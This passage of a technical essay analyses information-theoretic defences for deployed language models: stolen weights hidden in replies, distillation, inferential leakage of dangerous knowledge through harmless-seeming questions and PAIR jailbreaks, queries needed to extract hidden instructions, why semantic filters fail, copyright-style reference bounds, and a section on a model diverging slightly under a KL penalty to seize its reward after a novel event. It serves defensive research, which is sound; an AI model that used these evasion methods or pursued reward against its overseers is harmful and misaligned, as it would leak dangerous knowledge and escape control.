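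The operator could also hold back each reply until it passes the check, and have the model write a new one if it fails. Recomputation would then limit all outgoing text, even if no one responded to alarms. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option. However, the server would have to check every reply instead of a small sample, and users would wait longer.

A bound on unexplained information could also help inspectors under an international AI agreement. Any undeclared results that left a data centre would have to fit within the outgoing bits that its declared work doesn't explain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate 0.1 hidden bits per token for such inspections, close to the 0.08 measured for Qwen3-30B.

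The size of the secret weights also affects how quickly a thief could steal them from an ordinary business. Many companies adapt a public model to their needs by adding a small private module, which may take up only 100 MB. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a team whose AI tools send out 1 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could take the module in 2.4 hours. If the team compressed its traffic to a tenth of its size, the theft would take about a day.

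### Copying the abilities instead of the file

A developer can copy a strong model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Recomputation can't detect this, because the strong model did write every answer and so there is no unexplained information to count.

An upload limit doesn't help much either. A billion tokens of answers would make a substantial training set, as large as the one Brown and colleagues used to repair their compressed model. A service that outputs 1 TB a day produces that many tokens in about three minutes. A limit low enough to stop those tokens from leaving would also stop the service from answering its customers.

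The weights are hard to steal because a thief needs a huge number of exact bits and can't guess any of them. A developer who distils the model instead can start from a capable open model and needs to learn only where the two differ. In terms of gain functions, the secret that matters to this developer is the model's behaviour, and even a partial copy has value. Brown and colleagues note that distilled copies typically perform significantly worse than the originals. That may not matter to someone who wants only one of the model's skills.

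To defend a model against distillation, its provider has to consider who is asking questions and what they receive. Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting how many questions each user can ask, withholding exact token probabilities and verifying the identity of heavy users. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a developer copying the model can get around the limit on each user by spreading the questions over many accounts.

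Distillation can also make the weights easier to steal. A hidden message is harder to detect if the accomplice can calculate almost the same token probabilities as the server. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an accomplice could train a small copy on the model's answers about one subject, and the intruder could then hide data only in replies on that subject.

Greenblatt warned that an intruder who has taken over the servers could use the model there, without the operator's monitoring, instead of stealing the weights. Greenblatt considered this probably much less serious than theft. The intruder would lose access once the operator regained control, but the answers obtained in the meantime could still do harm, and a few of them would fit easily within any upload limit.

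## Measuring how much dangerous knowledge leaks over many answers

Upload limits do little against a user who wants one dangerous fact, so the operator has to measure what the user learns instead of how much text leaves the system. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) proposed a way to measure this over a series of answers that each look harmless.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden inferences

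Most safety tests check whether a user can make a chatbot write something forbidden. The tester lists the forbidden outputs for each question, and an attack scores 1 if the reply is on the list and 0 otherwise. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Glukhov and colleagues call someone who attempts a jailbreak a security adversary.

An inferential adversary wants particular information and doesn't care which words convey it. Suppose a clinic's chatbot must not say what illness a patient has. It could pass every test for forbidden outputs and still tell the patient's employer which department sent the bill and how long the treatment usually lasts. Each answer seems harmless, but together they may identify the illness. Making the chatbot more resistant to jailbreaks would not help, because the employer can get these answers without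 a jailbreak.

Glukhov and colleagues compare this to the early history of data privacy. Organisations removed names from their databases and assumed this made people anonymous, but researchers could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details.

### Scoring a change in belief

To measure what an inferential adversary gains, Glukhov and colleagues compare the user's belief in the forbidden answer before and after the conversation. Impermissible information leakage is

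p_after × log (p_after / p_before)

The logarithm is the same as Clarkson and colleagues' measure of flow. It depends only on the ratio, so it gives 3.17 bits both for a user whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and for one whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009. The first user now knows the answer and the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by the final belief separates them:

0.9 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.85 bits

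0.009 × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.029 bits

The score still depends heavily on the user's initial chance of being right. A rise from 0.001 to 0.5 scores 4.48 bits and a rise from 0.5 to 1 scores only 1 bit, although each adds about 50 percentage points. Additive leakage would be almost the same for both.

Glukhov and colleagues rejected mutual information as a measure of leakage because it counts growing confidence in any answer, including harmless ones. Suppose a question has four possible answers, the user thinks them equally likely, and only A is forbidden. A reply that convinces the user of B removes 2 bits of uncertainty, which mutual information would count as a leak. Impermissible information leakage is zero because the user's confidence in A has fallen to zero.

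### An experiment with two small models as users

They tested the measure on multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public collection that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They kept 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified as unsafe.

A small language model played the user, because a tester can read how likely it rates each option directly from its token probabilities. The experiment used either Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has no safety training, or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has some. The small model could send up to six messages to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama-Guard screened the messages and replies, and a second filter, Prompt-Guard, checked for jailbreaks.

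The small model either asked related questions that seemed harmless or used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that keeps rewriting a request until it works. The researchers left out questions that the small model was already nearly certain about. The table gives the average leakage with its standard error, and the p-value for the difference between the two methods.

| Topic and small model | Related questions | Jailbreak | p-value |
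|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.0342 |
| Biology, Llama | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Chemistry, Mistral | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Chemistry, Llama | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

Related questions leaked more in all four comparisons, but the chemistry result for Mistral could easily be due to chance. Mistral's biology result is also weak, because its p-value is above 0.0125, the threshold after a cautious correction for running four tests. The evidence for Llama is much stronger.

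Glukhov and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm in these scores. If it is 2, a score of 0.95 would mean that a user who started out 25% sure of the right answer became about 67% sure, and a score of 0.16 would mean that the same user became about 34% sure.

Related questions also set off the filters less often, on average 0.03 to 0.34 times per attack, compared with 0.13 to 2.07 times for the jailbreak. An operator who bans users after several warnings would therefore catch the jailbreakers first.

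*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports a larger experiment with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions. The experiment used three small models and four large ones, and added a third filter. Related questions again leaked more on average. In one biology example, the small model initially gave the right answer a 10% probability and a wrong one 84%. The related questions raised the right answer's probability to 98.5%, a leakage of 3.25 bits. The jailbreak raised it to 80%, a leakage of 2.4 bits.

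One of the large models had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy on the collection's biology questions had fallen from 82% to 44% (guessing would give 25%). Asking it the related questions still worked about as well as before. A model that can no longer answer a forbidden question may still know the ordinary facts from which someone can work out the answer.

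These scores may overstate how much the large model contributed, because they compare the small model's beliefs before and after the whole exchange and so include anything it gained from its own reasoning. When Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own yes-or-no questions, it did almost as well as with answers from Opus. Glukhov and colleagues do not report a similar control.

The test was also easier than causing real harm, because the right answer was always among the options. The experts behind the collection did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous. But the small models were weak by current standards and often asked poor questions, and Glukhov and colleagues expect better models to extract much more. The method is of little use for some forbidden answers, which are isolated facts that do not follow from anything harmless.

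### A budget for many answers

To limit this kind of leakage, Glukhov and colleagues define a guarantee called information censorship. The operator sets a budget ε for k answers. The leakage, averaged over the replies the system might give, must not exceed ε, whatever prior the user has and whichever k questions they ask. If several answers are forbidden, the guarantee applies to the sum of their leakages.

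Nobody can check every possible series of questions. Glukhov and colleagues therefore offer a theorem that starts from a limit ε₁ on any single answer:

leakage from k answers ≤ k × ε₁ + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k

The term D_j measures how strongly answer j depends on the earlier answers once the forbidden answer is known. If there is no such dependence, every D_j is zero and the budget is the sum of the single-answer limits.

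The dependence terms can account for the whole leak. Suppose the forbidden question is whether two colleagues work the same shift, and each is independently equally likely to work days or nights. A reply that gives one person's shift reveals nothing about whether the two match, but a second reply that gives the other's shift answers the question. If "yes" and "no" both count as forbidden answers, each reply leaks 0 bits by itself and the pair leaks 1 bit. All of it comes from D₂, since someone who knows whether the shifts match can work out the second shift from the first.

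Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the dependence terms might vanish if every reply follows from a single true answer that the model knows. In the shift example, they do not vanish even if the chatbot always tells the truth, because the replies depend on more than whether the shifts match. The same is true of any two harmless facts that become dangerous only in combination. An operator who assumes independence will miss the attack the guarantee was meant to stop.

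The theorem can fail even when the answers are independent. Suppose a user is 90% sure of a forbidden answer. If that answer is correct, each reply is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and if it is wrong, every reply is "yes". One reply leaks about 0.0065 bits on average, so by the theorem five replies should leak at most 0.033 bits, but they leak 0.075. The last step of the proof sums over all possible answers, although the measure counts only the forbidden ones.

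The same theorem does hold for mutual information, which counts every answer. If users update their beliefs correctly, the average impermissible leakage is at most the mutual information, so an operator could budget for mutual information instead. That would be safer but would also restrict replies that only strengthen a user's belief in something harmless.

### Withholding answers at random

The 2024 preprint describes a mechanism for keeping each answer within its limit. For every question, the system either passes on the model's reply or sends an empty one, and decides at random. The probability of passing on the reply is

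t = ε₁ / (worst-case leakage of one answer)

or 1 if the worst case is already within the limit. An empty reply teaches the user nothing, so passing on only a share t of the replies reduces the average leakage to that share. Glukhov and colleagues adapted the idea from a survey method that protects respondents by making some of their answers random.

Suppose the most revealing answer would take a user from 25% sure to certain, a leakage of 2 bits. The operator sets a budget of 0.1 bits for 20 independent answers, or 0.005 bits each. The system can then pass on only 0.005 / 2 of its answers, or one in 400, and must return empty replies for the rest. A user who asks 20 questions has a 95% chance of getting only empty replies.

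If empty replies are worthless to honest users, their expected benefit falls to the same share t, a quarter of one percent. The guarantee covers the worst possible question, so unless the operator can reliably tell which questions are safe, the system has to withhold answers to harmless requests, such as those for cake recipes, as often as any others.

The mechanism also doesn't make any single leak smaller. Of a million people who each ask 20 questions, about 49,000 will receive at least one real reply, and it may contain the whole answer. As with the all-or-nothing program, the average leak is low even though a few disclosures are complete. In the shift example, the mechanism would do nothing, because neither answer leaks anything alone and the system would pass on both.

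A budget of 0.1 bits is also much looser here than it would be for min-capacity. By the Miracle theorem, a min-capacity of 0.1 bits can raise expected harm by at most 7%. But an average impermissible leakage of 0.1 bits allows a belief that starts at one in a million to rise to almost 0.8% on average, nearly 8,000 times higher. The measure gives little weight to beliefs that remain small, but a 0.8% chance of a correct guess is a large risk if that guess would cause a catastrophe.

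### The cost to honest users

Random withholding is crude, and a better mechanism might block dangerous answers while leaving useful ones alone. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on how well any mechanism can do this. They measure an answer's usefulness by the mutual information between the answer and whatever the honest user wants to know. For any system whose answers each leak at most ε,

usefulness ≤ ε + R + P

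R is how uncertain someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about the useful knowledge. P is how much the reply reveals about the permissible answers to the forbidden question. The inequality holds for every forbidden question and every prior the operator considers, so the lowest total among them sets the limit.

Suppose an honest user needs 10 bits of information, and knowing a forbidden answer would supply 9 of them. R is then 1 bit. If ε is 0.1 and P is zero, the user can learn at most 1.1 bits from a reply. If a doctor and a poisoner want the same fact about a drug, R is zero and the doctor learns almost nothing. Knowing how to poison someone doesn't help answer a question about baking, so R is large for a baker and the bound hardly restricts the reply.

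The bound is only an upper limit on usefulness, so it does not show that a mechanism can give the baker full answers and the poisoner none.

### What the operator would have to know

The guarantee requires the operator to have a complete list of forbidden questions and answers, and to know what users already believe. The next section discusses how an operator might write the list. If a reply reveals a forbidden answer completely, the leakage is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the user gave that answer beforehand. That is 2 bits if p is 25%, but about 20 bits if p is one in a million. At 20 bits, the system in the example could pass on only one answer in 4,000. The leakage has no upper limit as p shrinks, so an operator who wants to cover every possible prior would have to withhold every reply that might reveal a forbidden answer.

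The budget must also apply to each person, but a service can usually track only accounts. If one in 400 questions gets a real reply, a person with 100 accounts can ask 2,000 questions and has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one real reply. Friends can also pool their answers. Even a perfect limit on each person would not cover what they learn from another company's chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues cite related work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which a weak model without safeguards carried out harmful tasks by getting a stronger, safe model to do parts of them.

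Finally, the theorem applies to a list of questions fixed in advance. In the experiment, the small model could choose its later questions after reading the earlier replies, as a real user would.

### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin approach repeated questions from the attacker's side. They ask how many queries someone needs in order to learn a target T, such as a chatbot's hidden instructions, when each reply provides a signal Z. Their formula for the minimum number is

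N_min = log₂ (1/ε) / I(Z;T)

Here ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, and I(Z;T) is the mutual information between one reply and the target. With a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64. The formula then gives 67 queries if each reply leaks 0.1 bits and 14 if it leaks 0.5 bits.

They compared this with attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, get harmful replies through jailbreaks, and recover articles that the researchers had made a model unlearn. When attackers saw only the answers, they needed about a thousand queries. Also showing them token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Lowering the temperature reduced the measured leakage and increased the number of queries needed.

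For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the measured leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. Exact halving would give a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the measured slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only reworded the same request showed no such pattern, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26.

These results are a good reason to hide a model's reasoning from untrusted users. They do not establish that an attacker needs at least N_min queries, and the formula cannot be a general minimum. Suppose the target is a yes-or-no fact, both answers are equally likely, and the model always states the right one. Each reply carries 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives seven for a 1% chance of failure.

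The standard argument, based on Fano's inequality, gives a much lower minimum for a yes-or-no target. With a 1% chance of failure, it is 0.92 / I(Z;T), about a seventh of Kaneko and Baldwin's figure. In *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) proved that log₂ (1/ε) divided by the Jensen-Shannon divergence is always enough independent samples to tell two equally likely possibilities apart. In this case the divergence equals the mutual information, so when yes and no are equally likely, the number of queries that Kaneko and Baldwin give as a minimum is always enough.

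The formula gets the general pattern right when each reply reveals little. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) explains that for two equally likely possibilities and weak signals, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to log (1/ε). But the number of queries needed can be well below what the formula gives. If a model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 40% of the time, independently on each try, a reply carries 0.029 bits and the formula gives 229 queries, but asking about 135 times and taking the majority answer is enough.

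For a long secret, such as a page of hidden instructions, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a sounder minimum that grows with the number of possible secrets. It applies only if I(Z;T) measures information about the secret itself. In their experiments, however, they measured information about a label that records whether the attack succeeded, and such a label can carry at most 1 bit.

A jailbreak fits the theory even less well, because the attacker is trying to get a harmful reply rather than learn a fixed fact. A lucky user may succeed on the first try however little each reply leaks. If the label describes the reply the attacker sees, that reply already determines the label, so showing the reasoning as well cannot add information about the label. A difference in measured leakage would then reflect how well the measuring program reads the text.

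### Estimates that err in the wrong direction

Even a correct formula would need a safe value for I(Z;T). Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it with three methods (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) and used the largest result. They call this conservative because the estimate remains a lower bound. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) confirms that MINE and InfoNCE approach the true mutual information from below.

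A defender, by contrast, needs a leakage estimate that is not too low. Leakage is in the denominator, so underestimating it makes the minimum number of queries too high. If each reply leaks 0.5 bits but the estimate is 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 67 queries instead of the 14 it would give with the correct value. An operator who then limits users to 50 queries would wrongly believe the secret was safe.

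The match with a slope of −1 does not rule out such an error. If every estimate were a fifth of the true leakage, all the points on the graph would shift sideways by the same distance and the slope would not change. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that none of the adaptive attacks they tried needed fewer queries than the formula allows, but a better attack might.

The estimates are not dependable lower bounds either. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that the random error of methods like MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information, and that existing methods can violate basic rules such as the data-processing inequality. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) reports large random errors for NWJ when the mutual information is high and the program processes few examples at a time. Taking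 the largest of three noisy results makes an overestimate more likely. An operator cannot tell whether a particular estimate is too high or too low.

More data would help only slowly. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a reliable lower bound calculated from N samples cannot be much larger than the logarithm of N. For a thousand samples, that is roughly 10 bits. A reply that prints a page of hidden instructions could leak hundreds of bits, and no method of this kind could detect more than a small part of them.

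Later work has used the formula with even less protection against underestimates. *Spore* (2026), which presents an attack for extracting private data from language models, sets the leakage at 1.5 bits per query. This figure comes from its experimental results, so a better attack would show that it was too low.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, Kaneko and Baldwin's university, suggests treating leakage as a budget. If each query leaks I bits and a user may send N queries an hour, the attacker gains at most N × I bits an hour. According to the article, timing and stored results can leak more. An operator would need an upper limit on I to guarantee the budget. For free text, the only limit that requires no assumptions is the vocabulary ceiling, which is too high to protect a short secret.

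## Deciding which information is dangerous

The budgets in the last section all start from a list of forbidden answers. *A False Sense of Safety* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes that list as given, but whoever writes the list must decide what makes information dangerous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by how the information reaches people, which the table illustrates with a school exam.

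| Type of hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | The answers to tomorrow's exam |
| Idea | The thought that the teacher may reuse last year's questions |
| Attention | A reminder that the answer book is in an unlocked cupboard, as everyone could have noticed |
| Template | A popular pupil who cheats, whom others imitate |
| Signalling | A question about the penalty for cheating, which makes the teacher suspect the pupil who asks |
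| Evocation | A vivid account of failing, which makes a nervous pupil panic |

Counting bits is a better measure of danger for data than for ideas or vivid accounts. An idea can be dangerous even when it is very short. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can help others achieve it, and a single "yes" can be enough to show that. A vivid account may do harm even if it contains no new facts.

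Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. Information can strengthen an enemy or a business rival, upset a market, feed an ideology, or spoil the ending of a novel for people who have not read it.

### What a list of dangerous facts misses

**The same fact serves good and bad ends.** A homeowner who asks which windows burglars try first wants to know where to fit better locks, but a burglar could use the same answer. Bostrom points out that even harm is sometimes right, as when the police harm a criminal by learning where he is and arresting him. The danger depends on the reader's purpose, which the text of an answer doesn't reveal.

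Harmless facts can combine into something harmful, as the two replies about colleagues' shifts did in the last section. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call the deliberate version a mosaic prompt. A user asks for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations, and each part has ordinary uses, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no grounds for blocking any of them. But the user has to know how the parts fit together.

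**How dangerous information is depends on what the reader already knows and can find elsewhere.** Exam answers are worthless to a pupil who has already seen them. Pointing out a fact found in every library can still be dangerous, because someone who wants to do harm would otherwise have to search through many possible methods. Identifying the best of 1,000 published methods takes only 10 bits and could save months of work.

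Bostrom warns that defenders can create this hazard, since an accurate list of a country's weak points is also useful to its enemies. An operator's list of forbidden questions can help attackers in the same way. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea, or that a chatbot refuses to discuss it, may conclude that the idea is valuable.

**False statements also do harm.** Bostrom sets them aside, but gives the example of telling people that a cancer-causing drug is safe, or that a safe drug causes cancer. By Clarkson and colleagues' measure of belief, both statements have a negative information flow if people believe them. A filter that checks only for gains in true knowledge would let them through.

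### Can a filter judge what a text enables?

A filter that blocks listed words is easy to evade, so many operators use another language model to judge what a text means. Glukhov and colleagues gave two arguments that no filter based on meaning can always be right.

The first is about programs, which chatbots often write. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers and deletes the user's photographs if it finds one. A filter would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether the program will ever delete anything. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, generalizes this. No procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

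The theorem applies only if the operator judges programs by what they do rather than how their code looks, and permits some behaviours but forbids others. It also requires programs to have unlimited memory and the filter to be correct every time. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory.

It also doesn't follow that a filter will often be wrong. An operator can choose a filter that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless, which never lets a harmful program through but blocks many useful ones. Virus detection is better evidence of the practical difficulty, because virus writers deliberately make their programs' behaviour hard to recognise.

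The second argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its reply into any reversible code the user asks for, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it. It also assumes that the filter receives only the reply, with no information about which codes the reader has.

A code can turn any forbidden sentence into any harmless one, such as "The roses need water". Since the reader might have that code, the filter must block the sentence about roses too. The same applies to every other text, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

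This conclusion depends on treating every conceivable code as a threat. A code book designed to turn the sentence about roses into the exam answers already contains those answers, so its owner doesn't need the chatbot. A choice among n possible replies can still give the reader at most log₂ n bits of information. The argument is much stronger for long replies and for general methods such as encryption, which can carry text the reader has never seen.

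Glukhov and colleagues concede that their second argument doesn't cover a filter that also checks the user's request, because such a filter can detect the instruction to use a code. But the instruction may itself be a program, and predicting what it does brings back the first problem. They also leave out filters that examine a model's internal calculations.

Even if a filter permits only two replies, a user can extract a forbidden text one bit at a time by asking enough questions. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

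### A bound that needs no definition of harm

An operator can try to avoid the problem by comparing the model with a safe reference model, one that the operator already accepts as harmless. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the reply y to some prompt, and s(y) the probability that the reference does. Suppose that no reply is more than 2^k times as likely as under the reference:

p(y) ≤ 2^k × s(y), for every reply y

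Let E be any set of replies, such as all the harmful ones. Adding up the inequality over the replies in E gives

p(E) = Σ p(y) ≤ 2^k × Σ s(y) = 2^k × s(E)

This works for every set, so the operator never has to specify which replies belong to E. If the reference is harmful once in a million replies and k is 10, the model is harmful at most about once in a thousand.

The factor 2^k is the same as in the Miracle theorem. Suppose that, whatever the secret is, the model's probability of giving each reply y is at most 2^k × s(y), where s(y) is the reply's probability under one fixed reference. Then the largest entry in each column of the channel's table is also at most 2^k × s(y). Since the probabilities s(y) add up to 1, the column maxima add up to at most 2^k, so the min-capacity is at most k bits.

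*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) introduced this kind of guarantee for copyright. In American law, someone who sues for infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with a reference model that never had access to the work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work in the training data, its replies to every prompt stay within k bits of that work's reference model.

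A reference model that was not trained on a long poem is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. If its probability of doing so is 2^(−400) and k is 20, the model's probability is at most 2^(−380).

To build a near access-free model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. They give each reply the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results up to sum to 1. In their example, each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise produces the same varied material as the other. Each model gives the other's memorised text a probability of zero, so the combined model never outputs either text. Scaling up doubles the probability of the shared material, which makes k equal to 1 bit.

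They also describe a filter that discards an ordinary model's replies when they exceed the limit. If half the replies pass, each one that passes becomes twice as likely, which adds one bit to k.

These methods suit dangerous knowledge less well than copyright, which protects wording rather than ideas. Rewording a dangerous idea doesn't make it safe, and a few bits may be enough to convey it, though they are rarely enough to infringe copyright. Many documents may also describe the same dangerous fact, so both halves of the training data would probably contain it.

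### Keeping a chatbot to its subject

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, adapted the method for companies that want a chatbot to discuss only one subject. They train a small guide model from scratch on texts about that subject. A large model L then writes a reply y to the prompt x, and the system releases it only if

log₂ (L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N

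G(y) is the probability that the guide gives to the reply, and N is the reply's length in tokens. If the reply fails, the large model tries again, up to T times in all, before the system declines to answer. For every prompt, the probability that the whole system M gives the reply y is then

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The guide never sees the prompt, so a cleverly written prompt cannot change G(y).

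The budget grows with the length of the reply. In a test with medical questions, the value of k that best separated medical replies from others was 5.35, which gives a factor of 2^535 for a 100-token reply. The bound can still be useful because the guide assigns an extremely low probability to any particular off-topic text. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic test texts.

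But each bound covers only one exact text. If a forbidden answer has a trillion possible wordings, each with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues recognise that no one can list every forbidden text, so they report the highest bound in a sample.

They suggest that a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply from the sample each year needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That bound is enough if the sample contains a single text, but with 1,000 texts it would allow up to about 315 such replies a year.

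The restriction also makes the chatbot less useful. Without it, the large model scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions. When Emde and colleagues counted only correct answers that would also pass the filter, the score was 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

An answer can stay on the subject and still be unsafe. A tax chatbot might reply "once a year" to a question about how often to shower, because the guide isn't given the question and "once a year" is a sensible answer about how often a tax report is due. Emde and colleagues add that the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot could therefore pass the test and still give dangerous advice.

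### Unsafe references and repeated questions

The bound is useful only if s(E) is small. If the reference gives harmful replies once in a thousand times, a limit of 10 bits allows the model to give them every time. The prompt can also make the reference unsafe. Vyas and colleagues consider a user who pastes in a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The reference would comply, so the bound allows the model to comply too. They find this acceptable, since copying a text into a word processor doesn't make the software responsible. An operator might not accept that reasoning if the pasted document were dangerous.

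The bound also covers only one reply at a time. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can meet it for every prompt and still reveal its entire training data. Suppose the reference answers every question by tossing a coin, and the model answers with the bit of its training data the user asks for. Each answer is at most twice as likely as under the reference, so the model meets the bound with k = 1 bit. Making k smaller only slows the extraction, because the user can still recover each bit by repeating the question and taking the majority answer.

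Aloni Cohen also shows that the method of splitting the data can fail on a single prompt. Suppose a user describes the ideas of a poem that appeared in only one half of the data. The model trained on that half always outputs the poem, while the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing it by accident. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every other text, so when these lower values are rescaled to sum to one, the poem's probability becomes one. The bound still holds, but k is about 40 bits for this prompt. An operator would have to set a maximum k and decline to answer when the two models disagree too much.

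Aloni Cohen's alternative compares what a user produces after any number of prompts with what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the work. Developers can guarantee a limit on this difference through differential privacy, which limits how much any one training item can affect the model. The proof of this guarantee requires that each copyrighted work influence at most one item in the training data. Dangerous facts that many documents repeat would not meet that condition.

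### Limits on average divergence

The bound on harmful events requires a limit on log₂ (p(y)/s(y)) for every reply y. Developers more often limit relative entropy, which is the average of this quantity over the model's replies, and that average can stay small even when the probability of a rare event changes a lot.

Suppose one in a million of the reference's replies is harmful, compared with one in a hundred of the model's, and the two otherwise behave the same. The model is then 10,000 times as likely to give a harmful reply, but the relative entropy is only about 0.12 bits. The table shows how far the chance of harm could rise under each type of limit.

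| Limit | Highest chance of harm, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|
| 10 bits for every reply | 0.1% |
| 10 bits on average | About 55% |

Vyas and colleagues do prove a similar bound for the average, but only if the log ratio rarely strays far from its mean.

Averages matter because developers use them in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce highly rated replies. To keep the model from changing too much, they penalise its average divergence from a base model that imitates human text. Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty is unreliable for advanced systems, because the base model only approximates the people it imitates.

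Suppose a trusted teacher would never ignore a pupil. An imitator that has seen a limited number of lessons can't be sure of this, so it assigns a 1% chance to ignoring a pupil. A model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the teacher, because the model sometimes ignores a pupil, which the teacher would never do.

Michael Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours simple ones. One such explanation is that people behave as usual until some new event occurs, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot refute this because the event has not happened yet.

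If describing the event, the reward and the switch to pursuing that reward takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives this explanation at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the ordinary one. A model can therefore wait for the event, pursue reward from then on, and diverge from the imitator by only about Δ bits in total. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

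One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A model trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) per conversation, the teacher could stay silent. With half that budget, it did so only part of the time.

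The smaller budget allows the trained teacher to always do something that the imitator does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Michael Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original imitator above the trained teacher in 85% of cases with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one.

Most of the divergence came from the first few silent replies. The share of silent replies was at least as large in longer conversations with the same total budget. Michael Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget allows a large, simple change in behaviour. It doesn't test whether a more capable model would wait for a new event and then seize control of its reward.

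Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the trusted person's behaviour gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. With high probability, it would never give an action a higher probability than the trusted person would, so a model that stayed close to it would also stay close to the person. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes the related argument that penalising divergence does not solve the problem when errors in the reward are occasionally extreme.

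### Filtered models as references

Vyas and colleagues suggest training a reference model only on a small, carefully checked dataset, or on data older than the work it must not copy. The nearest equivalent for dangerous knowledge is a model trained on data from which its developers have removed dangerous documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) advocate such filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download.

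Developers would still have to decide which documents are dangerous, but they could be more cautious than someone filtering replies. They could remove a whole topic from the reference model's training data without refusing any questions from users, as long as they set k high enough for the main model to discuss the topic.

Removing knowledge from the reference model doesn't always make a dangerous answer unlikely. Suppose the missing step in a procedure is a choice among 1,000 common materials. A reference with no information about the procedure still picks the right one 0.1% of the time, so a limit of 10 bits allows the main model to name it almost every time. If the procedure requires ten such choices, the reference gets them all right with probability 10⁻³⁰, and the same limit keeps the main model's chance below about 10⁻²⁷. Filtered references are therefore more promising for blocking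 long, detailed instructions than for blocking a single missing fact.

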